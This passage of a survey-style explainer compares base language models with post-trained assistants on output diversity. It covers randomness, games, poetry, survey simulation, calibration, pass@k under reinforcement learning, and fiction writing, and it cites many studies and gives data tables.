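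The base model may also have been at a disadvantage because every model wrote at a temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the base model, and low temperatures encourage repetition loops. The base model's very low score for distinct word sequences is consistent with looping stories. That score rose only to 0.36 at the recommended settings, so temperature was at most part of the problem. A base model with 7 billion parameters can also become incoherent over a long story for reasons unrelated to sampling. The study did not test larger models, and a stronger base model might lose fewer comparisons.

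The low temperature can't explain the difference in variety, because it reduced the variety of the base model's outputs. At the recommended settings, the base model reached 7.9 modes. But the researchers ran this check only on the base model, so it's unknown how much variety the assistants would have gained from a higher temperature.

### Random numbers

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) chose tasks in which being predictable is a failure. At both 8 and 70 billion parameters, they compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four models built on it. Three came from Tulu, an open post-training recipe: one after SFT, one trained with DPO, and one after the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's assistant, Llama-Instruct.

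The simplest task was to produce a random whole number from 0 to 10. The researchers collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. The base models' answers were fairly evenly spread, though 7 was the most common. Post-training exaggerated this bias. The assistants' answers deviated from an even spread at least roughly ten times as much as the base models' did, and Llama-Instruct gave 7 most of the time. Of the four assistants, the one with only SFT deviated least.

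Turning up the temperature did not fix this. West and Potts raised it for the 8-billion-parameter assistants until the next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's, but the numbers the assistants produced were still less even. Much of the extra probability went to tokens that were not valid answers, as with the fragments of code in the doctor stories.

The results changed when the models had to write ten random numbers in a row. The table gives a chi-square statistic for how far the overall counts were from an even spread, so lower is better.

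| Size | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tulu, SFT only | Tulu with DPO | Tulu, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 13.9 | 115.1 | 52.3 | 100.8 | 129.1 |
| 70 billion | 29.2 | 43.6 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 |

At the larger size, all three Tulu models spread their numbers more evenly than the base model did. The numbers an assistant has already written are part of its input and can make it less likely to repeat them, which evens out the counts.

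Assistant training also makes the sequence less random. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 should have none. Every assistant most often produced no repeats, while the base models most often produced three, the same as a real random number generator. The base models are therefore better for simulating dice, but the assistants' tendency to avoid repeats helps when the goal is to cover a range of options evenly. Some methods for getting varied output without a base model use this tendency.

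### Games against an opponent who can read the odds

Random numbers are easy to get from ordinary software, so West and Potts also tested two games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 ten-round games against a program that had access to the probabilities of the model's next move and always played whatever would beat the most likely one. In hide and seek, the program searched the place where the model was most likely to hide.

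The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 in rock-paper-scissors and about 71 in hide and seek.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8 billion | Rock-paper-scissors, 70 billion | Hide and seek, 8 billion | Hide and seek, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
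| Tulu with DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in all four columns, and the SFT-only model came second in three of them. That ordering fits the calculation for preference training, which narrows the outputs further after SFT. The base models were still far from random. In rock-paper-scissors, they typically gave their most likely move a probability of about one half, when one third would be ideal. The larger Llama-Instruct was at times almost completely predictable. All the assistants also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

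The scores overstate the practical disadvantage, because a real opponent would not see a model's probabilities and would have to infer its habits from play. An assistant with access to a programming tool could also use a random number generator to choose its moves. The games test the models' own distributions against an opponent that can exploit them, and the base models did clearly better at both sizes.

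### The poetry contest

For the last experiment, West and Potts had the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model write four-line poems on coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. They drew five poems at random from each model for each topic. Workers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, then compared pairs of poems, with separate questions about which was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. The four topics and three questions made 12 contests of 15 poems each, with 720 comparisons in all. The researchers ranked the poems in each contest and counted how many winners each model had written.

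| Contests won, out of four | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tulu, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasantness | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preference | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The base model's winning coffee poem is about adenosine and the brain's receptors, while the assistants mostly wrote about aroma and morning. All five of Llama-Instruct's coffee poems contain the words "Lifting fog", and all five of its sleep poems begin with "Softly". Each poem is passable on its own, and a reader would notice the repetition only after seeing several.

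The judges' rankings suggest how this tendency could arise. Poems ranked as more pleasant also tended to rank higher for preference (a correlation of 0.34), while originality had almost no relation to preference (−0.08). Training a model on preferences like these would reward pleasantness but not originality.

Only the originality result is hard to explain by chance. If the three models were equally likely to win each contest, a given model would win all four about 1% of the time and none about 20% of the time, so the base model's failure to win any on pleasantness proves little. Its single win on preference is about what chance would produce. But its poems had the lowest median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15, so most of them were less popular than the assistants' poems.

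The design also deliberately favours variety. West and Potts argue that people judge art by its best examples, and a contest rewards the single best poem out of five. A model whose poems vary widely is more likely to produce an exceptionally good one, even if its average poem is worse. This matches how a writer might use a base model, generating many poems and keeping one, but is less relevant to someone who takes the first poem. The judges were ordinary readers, and each poem took part in only eight comparisons per contest, so the finer details of the rankings are uncertain.

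### Predicting and acting

An earlier paper, *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), proposed that the narrowing results from what assistants are for. It measured how well models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families predicted existing text before and after RLHF. The assistants did worse than their base models on every kind of text tested, including conversations with chat assistants. The base models stayed ahead even after both received the same further training on the test material.

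Li and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They adjusted the sampling so that base models and assistants used a similar variety of short word sequences overall, but the assistants still repeated long passages across answers. On average, the most common run of about ten words appeared in 60% of an assistant's answers to a prompt. When asked for the differences between Python and JavaScript, one assistant built nearly every answer around the same sentences in the same order.

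They interpret these fixed passages as a kind of outline. A model that writes a long answer one token at a time can't plan well if its own next paragraph is uncertain, and settling on familiar passages makes its later text predictable. A model that predicts other people's documents, by contrast, has to preserve the real uncertainty about what comes next. They argue that a model with limited capacity must get worse at one task as it gets better at the other.

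The experiments show that the ability to act and the ability to predict text diverged in a few models from 2023 and 2024, but not that this has to happen. Repeated passages could equally be a side effect of a reward model that scored certain phrases highly, as the preference formula implies, with no planning involved. If the trade-off is real, though, predicting text, the base model's original job, would be an exception to Gwern Branwen's argument that a system able to act can also do everything a passive one can.

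*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) also found that base models predicted what people do better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average differences were small, with effect sizes of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they appeared across model families, sizes and prompt formats. Newer generations of Qwen base models predicted people better than older ones, and the gap between the base models and their assistant versions grew. The best predictor was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, but the latest Qwen generations have no base model that large to compare it with.

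## Sampling a spread of answers: surveys, probabilities and repeated attempts

Some tasks use a model's whole distribution of answers instead of its single best one. Researchers use models to simulate survey respondents, read token probabilities as a measure of confidence, or let a model attempt a problem hundreds of times and keep any answer that passes a check. Diversity collapse should make assistants worse at all three, and it often does, but an assistant can sometimes achieve the same goal with a different method.

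### Simulating a survey

Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2023), using a prompt that describes a respondent and having the model answer a survey question as that person. For a base model, the description can be the opening of an interview or a first-person profile. The researcher samples an answer or reads the probability of each option, repeats this for many respondents and averages the results.

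Suppose a town wants to know whether residents would pay to keep a lighthouse lit, and 40% of its adults are 65 or older.

| | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities, aged 65 or older | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Model's probabilities, under 65 | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Weighted average | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Real survey | 60% | 30% | 10% |

A common measure of error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Here the differences are 8, 5 and 3 points, so the distance is 0.08. If a model instead always gives each group's most likely answer, every older resident says yes and every younger one says no, so the result is 40% yes and 60% no. The distance rises to 0.30 and the majority switches to no, although the model ranks the options as before.

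In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues built a standard test from Pew Research Center polls and found that base models matched the distributions of human answers more closely than assistants did. Later studies disagreed about whether the method works. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues point out that most of the negative results came from assistants. They also point out that researchers had confused asking a model to answer as one respondent at a time with asking it to state the percentages for a whole population in one reply.

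They tried both tasks with three pairs of models on 59 Pew questions about the economy, for the general public and for six groups such as Republicans and Protestants. When the models played respondents, they answered in free text and another model sorted the answers into the survey's options. The table shows the average total variation distance, where lower is better.

| Model pair | Base, as respondents | Assistant, as respondents | Base, stating percentages | Assistant, stating percentages |
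|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models simulated survey respondents much better than the assistants did, even though the assistants ran at a temperature of 1.5 to make their answers more varied. But giving each option 25% would have scored 0.271, about as well as the base models. On a measure that treats "somewhat agree" as a near miss for "strongly agree", though, all three base models clearly beat this equal split.

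The base models also reproduced differences between groups more accurately. They shrank these differences to about 70% of their real size, while the assistants roughly doubled them, which suggests that the assistants' answers were stereotyped. This is a reason to use a base model for believable individual interviews, but asking a large assistant for the percentages works better when those are all someone needs. Claude Opus 4.6 got the best score in the study, 0.142, this way, though it has no public base version to compare.

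In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave the assistant GPT-4o each combination of persona and question 50 times. In 57% of cases, it returned the same answer every time. Across 100 Pew questions, averaging over personas produced a distance of 0.46 from the real survey answers, and copying the personas from the survey's real respondents did not help. Asking once for the population's percentages cut the distance to 0.22. Shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls gave 0.36, which may help someone who needs a separate answer from each persona.

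To find the cause, the researchers asked smaller models to draw from simple distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B. Olmo 2's average error rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further training alone did not raise the error. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, had a slightly lower error than the original base model (0.17 against 0.20), while the assistant version's error was 0.54. The base models still sampled poorly, and all of them failed on both five-option distributions.

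### Where assistants and survey-trained models do better

In the largest comparison, assistants did better overall than base models. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas and gambles. A score of 0 means a model did no better than an equal split across the possible answers, and 100 means a perfect match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 40.8, and the best base model, Olmo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Qwen2.5 72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 as an assistant.

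Hu and colleagues used the method that works best for each kind of model in the comparison, reading the base models' token probabilities but asking the assistants to state percentages. The result shows that a researcher can forecast survey answers better with a large assistant than with its base model, but not that the assistant can role-play the respondents.

The advantage also depends on how much people disagree. Across 13 pairs of models, post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The benefit shrank steadily as opinion became more divided and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 is unanimity and 1 an even split. For a yes-or-no question, that is a majority of about 76%. Where opinion was more divided than that, the base models scored higher. Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training helps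 by making models better at following the task and hurts by making their answers too concentrated, and that the first effect is several times larger on average.

Training on survey data can avoid the concentration. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,229 Pew questions, using each group's full distribution of answers as the target. If 30% of Southerners choose an option, the loss is lowest when the model gives it 30%. On new Pew topics, this reduced the error of Llama 3 70B from 0.138 to 0.094. By the same measure, an equal split scores 0.178 and a fresh sample of real people scores 0.031. A tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 0.096, so the survey data mattered more than the size of the model. The tuned models are neither assistants nor pure next-token predictors of ordinary text.

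*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* reported less favorable results in November 2026. It compared models' predictions with people's answers to 22 questions. The real answers had an average variance of 0.10. Two fine-tuned models came close to this level of disagreement, predicting 0.09, while a model without the extra training predicted 0.06. But the fine-tuned models' full distributions differed detectably from the real ones on at least 21 of the 22 questions. A survey designer could use such a model to find questions on which people will disagree, but not to replace the survey.

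### Losing the ability to take another view

A narrow default would matter less if the user could always override it. An assistant that leans towards individualism by default can still serve a collectivist if it adopts a collectivist view when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) call this ability in-context steerability and test whether training on one view damages it.

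The study used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question had two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural scale. The researchers trained each copy of a model towards one end of one scale, then tested it on questions it had not seen. A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the matching answer when told to favour each end of the scale.

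Before SFT, a Llama 3.1 model was steerable on 88% of the questions. Afterwards, steerability was 0.9%, and the model gave the trained answer by default on nearly every question. Steerability also fell on questions about work and family, two topics that Dierking and colleagues had left out of the training.

The model had mostly stopped recognising which answer fitted the requested view. When asked only to match answers to descriptions of views, it succeeded for both ends on 11% of the questions, down from 76%. Brief training on this matching task brought both recognition and steerability back above 90%, while the model largely kept its trained default. The earlier training had therefore made the other view hard to elicit but had not erased it.

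Preference training caused similar losses, and their size depended heavily on the strength of the KL penalty, β. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO at several values of β, and the spread of its default answers collapsed at all of them. Steerability stayed above 80% with β at 2, but fell below 25% with β at 0.05, which is within the range Slocum and colleagues call typical. A developer can thus give a model a firm default and still leave it steerable toward other views, if the KL penalty is strong enough.

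Several features of the experiment make the loss look worse than it would be in practice. Every training question pushed the model in the same direction, whereas real post-training mixes many goals and often rewards following instructions. The 0.9% figure comes from multiple-choice questions. When the same models wrote open-ended answers, their answers still supported the opposite view on request, but less strongly (5.1 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, down from 6.3). GPT-4.1 mini was already an assistant, so that part of the study compares an assistant with a more narrowly trained one.

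*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compares assistants with base models and reports that current assistants struggle to adapt to examples in the prompt. It also describes a form of post-training designed to preserve this ability. On multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models predicted the answers better than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. On free-text tasks, they mostly matched the base models. This loss therefore comes from how developers usually train assistants, and a different training method can avoid most of it.

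### Reading probabilities as confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 30 points. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still do no better than guessing, for example by giving every option 25% on a balanced four-option test.

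Next-token training encourages calibration because a model minimises its average loss by giving each token the probability with which it occurs. This calibrates the model to what people write, including popular mistakes, but what people write about exam questions is usually correct.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) made the best-known comparison. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match clearly worse. Narrowing the spread of answers can cause this without any loss of knowledge. Suppose a base model assigns 60% probability to its preferred answer on each of a set of two-option questions and is right 60% of the time. If post-training squares the odds on every question, the model gives the same answers with 69% confidence but is still right 60% of the time, which makes it 9 points overconfident.

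The effect persists in newer models. In *Spectrum Tuning*, the assistant versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than their base versions in all ten comparisons. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of research on hallucination, attributes the poorer calibration to training that encourages detailed and definitive answers.

Token probabilities are also limited because, as *CALIBER* (2026) notes, they measure confidence in the next token and not in the correctness of an answer. A model may almost always answer Canberra but begin sometimes with "Canberra" and sometimes with "The capital", which lowers the first token's probability. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem by reducing the answer to one letter, which is one reason base models look so good on them.

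Users often ask an assistant to state its confidence instead, which works badly without special training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the stated numbers cluster around a few values and separate right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's own token probabilities do. *BAS* (2026) measured calibration errors of typically 60 to 90 points on the factual questions in SimpleQA. A correction fitted on questions with known answers cut these to a few points. The corrected numbers match the model's accuracy on average, but if a model reports 95% for nearly everything, the correction can only replace 95% with one lower number, which doesn't show which answers are wrong.

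In *BaseCal* (2026), the assistant writes an answer, and its base model then reads the same prompt and answer and assigns a probability to each token. The average of these probabilities is the confidence score. Users can keep the assistant's answers and benefit from the base model's calibration, but only for model families whose base checkpoint is available. Developers can also reward calibration during reinforcement learning, which *CALIBER* describes as a current trend. If that works well, users will no longer need a base model to get reliable confidence scores.

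### Many attempts at a checkable problem

A program can run unit tests on code, and a proof checker can verify a proof. When checking is this cheap, a model only has to be right once in many attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all the problems in a test. Researchers estimate it by drawing n answers, where n is at least k, and counting the c correct ones:

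```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only wrong answers. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 56 of those contain only wrong answers. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

A model that solves fewer problems on its first attempt can still solve more of them when k, the number of attempts, is large. Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 80% of attempts but never solves the second. With enough attempts, the base model is likely to solve both problems, one more than the trained model can.

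| | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 42% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The base model takes the lead at 14 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model only when a program confirms its answer. On mathematics, they compared base versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with models trained directly from them. The trained models were far ahead on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a base Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

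Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, which often help, so the setup did not favour them. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but does not teach it to solve new ones. Training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions did expand the range of problems it could solve.

The size of the effect depends on how long training lasts. These are their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of olympiad-style problems:

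| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 training steps, the trained model is only negligibly behind the base model at 256 attempts. Models trained with three of the six algorithms compared finished slightly above the base model on this test, and all six did so on an easier one. In the short runs, the base model is better described as catching up than as winning, but in the longer run the trained model falls meaningfully behind.

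### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by chance. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, on which a base model reached 100% after 8,192 attempts. Blind guessing among 30 answers would find the right one within 256 attempts 99.98% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and blind guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

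Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They removed the AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer without showing any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was sound. Six problems is a small sample, but the pattern also appeared in programming, where passing every unit test by luck is nearly impossible. The programming experiments started from models that had already gone through post-training, though, so they are weak evidence about base models.

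### Why training loses rare solutions

If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts and training samples eight answers, there is a 15% chance that any of them is correct, so training usually has no success to reinforce. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to such problems, on which the model can settle on a wrong approach before training has sampled the rare right one. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a matching result from a controlled setting, where a model learned a new action only after that action had succeeded in enough groups of attempts.

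*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Further updates on these problems can't extend the range of problems the model can solve, but they keep concentrating its answers. Both explanations suggest remedies, such as drawing more answers to hard problems and dropping easy ones. Yue and colleagues tried the first, raising the number of answers from 8 to 32. This improved results at large k, but the base model still did better.

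### Evidence for and against new abilities

Several later studies support the claim that reinforcement learning mostly makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The paper still concludes that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

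Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 released models and found that much of their advantage came from finishing an answer within the token limit or making fewer mistakes on problems the starting model could already solve. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang reviewed 144 physics problems that seemed to fall into this second group, and only 3.5% held up on closer inspection. The starting models already reasoned at length before answering, so they were not base models, and Yang used only eight attempts per problem.

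The strongest opposing evidence comes from tasks other than short mathematics questions. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information over many steps. The trained agent's best result from two attempts beat the starting model's best from 16. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, however, the base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up, so 16 may be too few to show whether the starting model would.

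*AuXSpec* (2026) tested models with up to 256 attempts per problem at writing formal conditions that a program's output must satisfy. With 256 attempts, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 96.3% of the problems, and its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved more problems with eight attempts than the starting model did with 256. It solved 33 problems that the starting model never did, and missed only one that the starting model solved. These results are hard to explain if training only made the starting model's existing solutions more likely, although the gap was still narrowing at 256 attempts.

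The starting model in *AuXSpec* had already gone through SFT, which removed most of the variety in the Think models that Karouzos and colleagues studied. Its base model might have solved some of those 33 problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question of new abilities as debated. So far, the claim that base models catch up is well supported for short mathematics problems and fairly brief training, but much less so for long tasks in which the model gets feedback as it works.

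## Writing fiction and poetry

A writer who uses a base model sets up the beginning of a book and lets the model carry on. The first page might look like this:

```
THE RELIEF BOAT
and Other Stories

by Ruth Calder

"Calder's keepers are practical people with bad secrets."
The Coastal Gazette

I. Paraffin

The boat came on Thursday with flour, paraffin and the wrong man.
```

The title page makes published prose more likely than a beginner's draft. The invented review sets a tone, and the first sentence gives the model a voice and an event to explain. The writer then generates several versions of the next paragraph, keeps the best one, cuts it where it goes wrong, edits the rest and generates again. Each edit also affects what the model writes next, because it predicts the next passage from everything on the page. A writer who already has a style can paste in a few finished pages instead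 of the invented opening.

With an assistant, a writer can describe the story and then ask for changes, such as having a character arrive a day earlier. A base model isn't trained to follow instructions, so to get a quarrel in the next scene, the writer has to type the remark that starts it. But a short request to an assistant leaves the characters, setting and plot to the model, which tends to reuse the same ones. Writers often get better results by settling the characters with the assistant first and then asking for one scene at a time.

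### The poems in "I Am Code"

The best-known book made with this method is *I Am Code* (2023), a collection of poems by code-davinci-002. OpenAI had built the model to write computer code and had not tuned it to behave like an assistant. Three friends, Brent Katz, Josh Morgenthau and the comedy writer Simon Rich, edited the book. Dan Selsam, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, introduced them to the company's models in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

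In *That Other Guy*, from the radio programme *This American Life*, Rich says they began by having the model imitate poets such as Philip Larkin but soon got bored. They then gave the model some of its own imitations and told it to continue in its own voice, about its joys, its hardships and its ambivalence towards the human world.

According to an extract from the book, published in Daily Maverick as *The tortured ‘I’ in AI*, the three never trimmed, combined or rewrote a poem. They told the model which poems they liked best and asked for more like them, so its own output became the few-shot prompt. They almost always used a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 256 tokens, according to *code-davinci-002*, the model's author page at its publisher, Hachette Book Group.

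Sharon Olds, a Pulitzer-winning poet, thought the poems were good enough to get their author waitlisted for a graduate writing programme. Rich also had the model write headlines for the satirical newspaper The Onion. In one, the budget of a Batman film swells because the director insists on using the real Batman. Rich thought the jokes were too weak to sell but better than most people could write.

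West and Potts cite the editors' view that model-written poems get worse with newer, more aligned models. Rich's own experience suggests that the problem was tuning rather than newness. Selsam later sent him headlines from a more recent model, also unreleased, and he found some good enough for The Onion.

The book is weak evidence of how the models compare. By August 2022 one of the editors was reading hundreds of poems a day, and the book contains the ones they liked. The ChatGPT verses quoted for comparison are typical answers to simple requests, with no similar search for the best. The editors also admit that they might have produced a very different book if they had fed the most cheerful poems back into the model.

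The model was hard to steer by request alone. When the editors asked for an upbeat poem about humans, it wrote in the voice of a god with the power to end the world, then repeated "I am the god" without stopping. Another poem mostly repeats the line "my creator is dead". Readers can mistake a repetition loop for anguish in a poem, but it would ruin most short stories.

### Branwen's argument about flat prose

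Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* that language models shouldn't be judged by their chatbots. He finds the constant contrasts and punchy lines of chatbot prose exhausting, and attributes this style to mode collapse and deliberate tuning for commercial use. In his view, a dull story from ChatGPT sets only a lower limit on how well the underlying model can write.

Branwen's clearest example is rhyme. Researchers who asked ChatGPT for free verse kept getting rhymed stanzas, and some concluded that language models can't write poetry. Branwen thinks a combination of tokenization and preference training is the more likely cause. Tokens hide the sounds of words, which makes ambitious rhyme difficult, and a model rewarded for safe, simple rhymes may learn to write them everywhere. Raters who think a poem should rhyme would have the same effect.

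A bad sample sets only a lower limit on a model's ability, so it can't prove that the model is unable to write a good one, or that the base model is much better. Branwen speculates that a new open base model, perhaps with a better way of sampling, could suddenly transform high-end writing. Open base models with hundreds of billions of parameters are now available, yet the AI prose that has beaten trained writers in blind tests came from assistants.

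### How predictable the stories are

Branwen's complaint can be measured in part. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave models the beginning of a published story and had them write the next sentence, at the same length as the author's. The test repeated this throughout each story. The same model then scored both sentences for surprise, meaning the average negative log probability of their tokens. These are the median ratios of human to model surprise for stories from The New Yorker:

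| Model | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.33 | 3.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 |

Post-training usually made the models' sentences more predictable relative to the author's, but it had little effect on Llama or Mistral. The base models' sentences were also much more predictable than the human writers', with ratios above 2 even when sampled at temperature 1 with no cutoff on unlikely tokens.

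Some of that gap comes from the method, because a model draws its own sentences from tokens to which it assigns high probability. Sui therefore relies more on a second measure, which is how much the preceding story raises the probability of the next sentence. This corrects for words that are likely in any context. On the New Yorker stories, the assistant was further from the human writers than its base model was in seven of 11 pairs, closer in three and level in one. The base models have an advantage on average, but it is less consistent than the first measure suggests.

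Surprise also predicts quality poorly. Sui scored the passages with a model trained on expert preferences and found average correlations of only 0.07 to 0.11 between quality and surprise, so surprise accounts for about 1% of the variation in quality. A strange detail improves a story when something later depends on it, and random sampling doesn't make that more likely.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether post-training makes models prefer predictable writing as well as produce it. Seven checkpoints from two small model families wrote 1,389 very short stories on prompts such as the last phone call ever made, and a model from the other family judged pairs of them. Post-training made the stories more predictable but barely increased the judges' preference for predictable stories. A writer could therefore plausibly use an assistant to sort a base model's drafts without discarding all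 the unusual ones, although larger models may behave differently.

Plots converge as well. For each of 10,272 prompts, *StoryScope* (2026) compared one human story with one from each of five AI models, using 304 narrative features. The five models' stories clustered tightly together, well apart from the human stories. The difference persisted after editing removed the models' stylistic habits, so asking an assistant to avoid the phrases it overuses would leave much of the sameness in place. Post-training may explain the convergence, but overlapping training data could contribute too.

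### The diversity gap on story prompts

*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) measured how much variety assistants lose when writing from the same story idea. It used 53 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people post a premise and others reply with stories. Each prompt had at least 50 human replies and came from a dataset that predates the wide use of chatbots. Five pairs of base models and assistants, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, wrote 50 stories per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95.

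Every story began with the first 20 tokens of a human reply. Without these openings, the base models often produced loops or text that wasn't a story. The different openings added some variety to the assistants' stories as well as the base models'.

One measure was the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct stories a set contains, much like the effective number of modes in Karouzos and colleagues' study. The researchers calculated it once from word sequences and once from vectors representing meaning. They also compared the model's stories with the human ones using precision, the share of model stories that resemble human ones, and recall, the share of human stories that resemble a model story.

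All five assistants wrote stories that were less varied in wording and meaning than those of their base models. Their precision was higher and their recall lower, which means that their stories were more reliably acceptable but covered less of what people had written. The assistants' stories varied more when the prompt was the plain document given to the base models instead of a request in the chat format, except that the variety of Llama's word sequences did not increase.

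The researchers could test two OLMo models after each stage of post-training. SFT reduced variety, DPO reduced it much more, and the final reinforcement learning stage changed it little. Karouzos and colleagues found the largest loss at SFT in the newer Olmo 3 models, so how much variety each stage removes depends on the training recipe.

### Using the base model to guide the assistant

Peeperkorn and colleagues then tried to restore some of the variety with a method they call conformative decoding, which consults both models for every token:

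1. The assistant assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. Top-p, set to 0.95 in the experiments, removes the tokens that the assistant considers unlikely.
3. The base model assigns its own probabilities to the tokens that remain.
4. The software mixes the two models' log probabilities with a weight, γ.
5. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1, draws a token and starts again.

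The score in the fourth step is:

```
score = γ × log(assistant probability) + (1 − γ) × log(base probability)
```

With γ at 0.5, as in the experiments, each token's new probability is proportional to the square root of the two probabilities multiplied together. In the lighthouse example, suppose post-training has made the lamp far more likely:

| Next token | Base | Assistant | Assistant with top-p 0.95 | Conformative decoding |
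|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 50% | 90% | 93% | 82% |
| candle | 30% | 7% | 7% | 18% |
| fire | 20% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The candle becomes more than twice as likely, but the fire stays out of the story because the assistant's cutoff removed it before the base model had any influence. The researchers chose this order because mixing before the cutoff gave more variety in early trials but often produced poor text.

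Under the formula for preference training, mixing at γ = 0.5 would have the same effect as training with β doubled, if the base model were the reference model and each answer were a single choice. In the earlier example, where 60% of judges prefer answer A and β is 0.1, the less popular answer would rise from 2% of outputs to 12%. This is only a rough guide, because real stories consist of hundreds of choices and the usual reference is the model after SFT.

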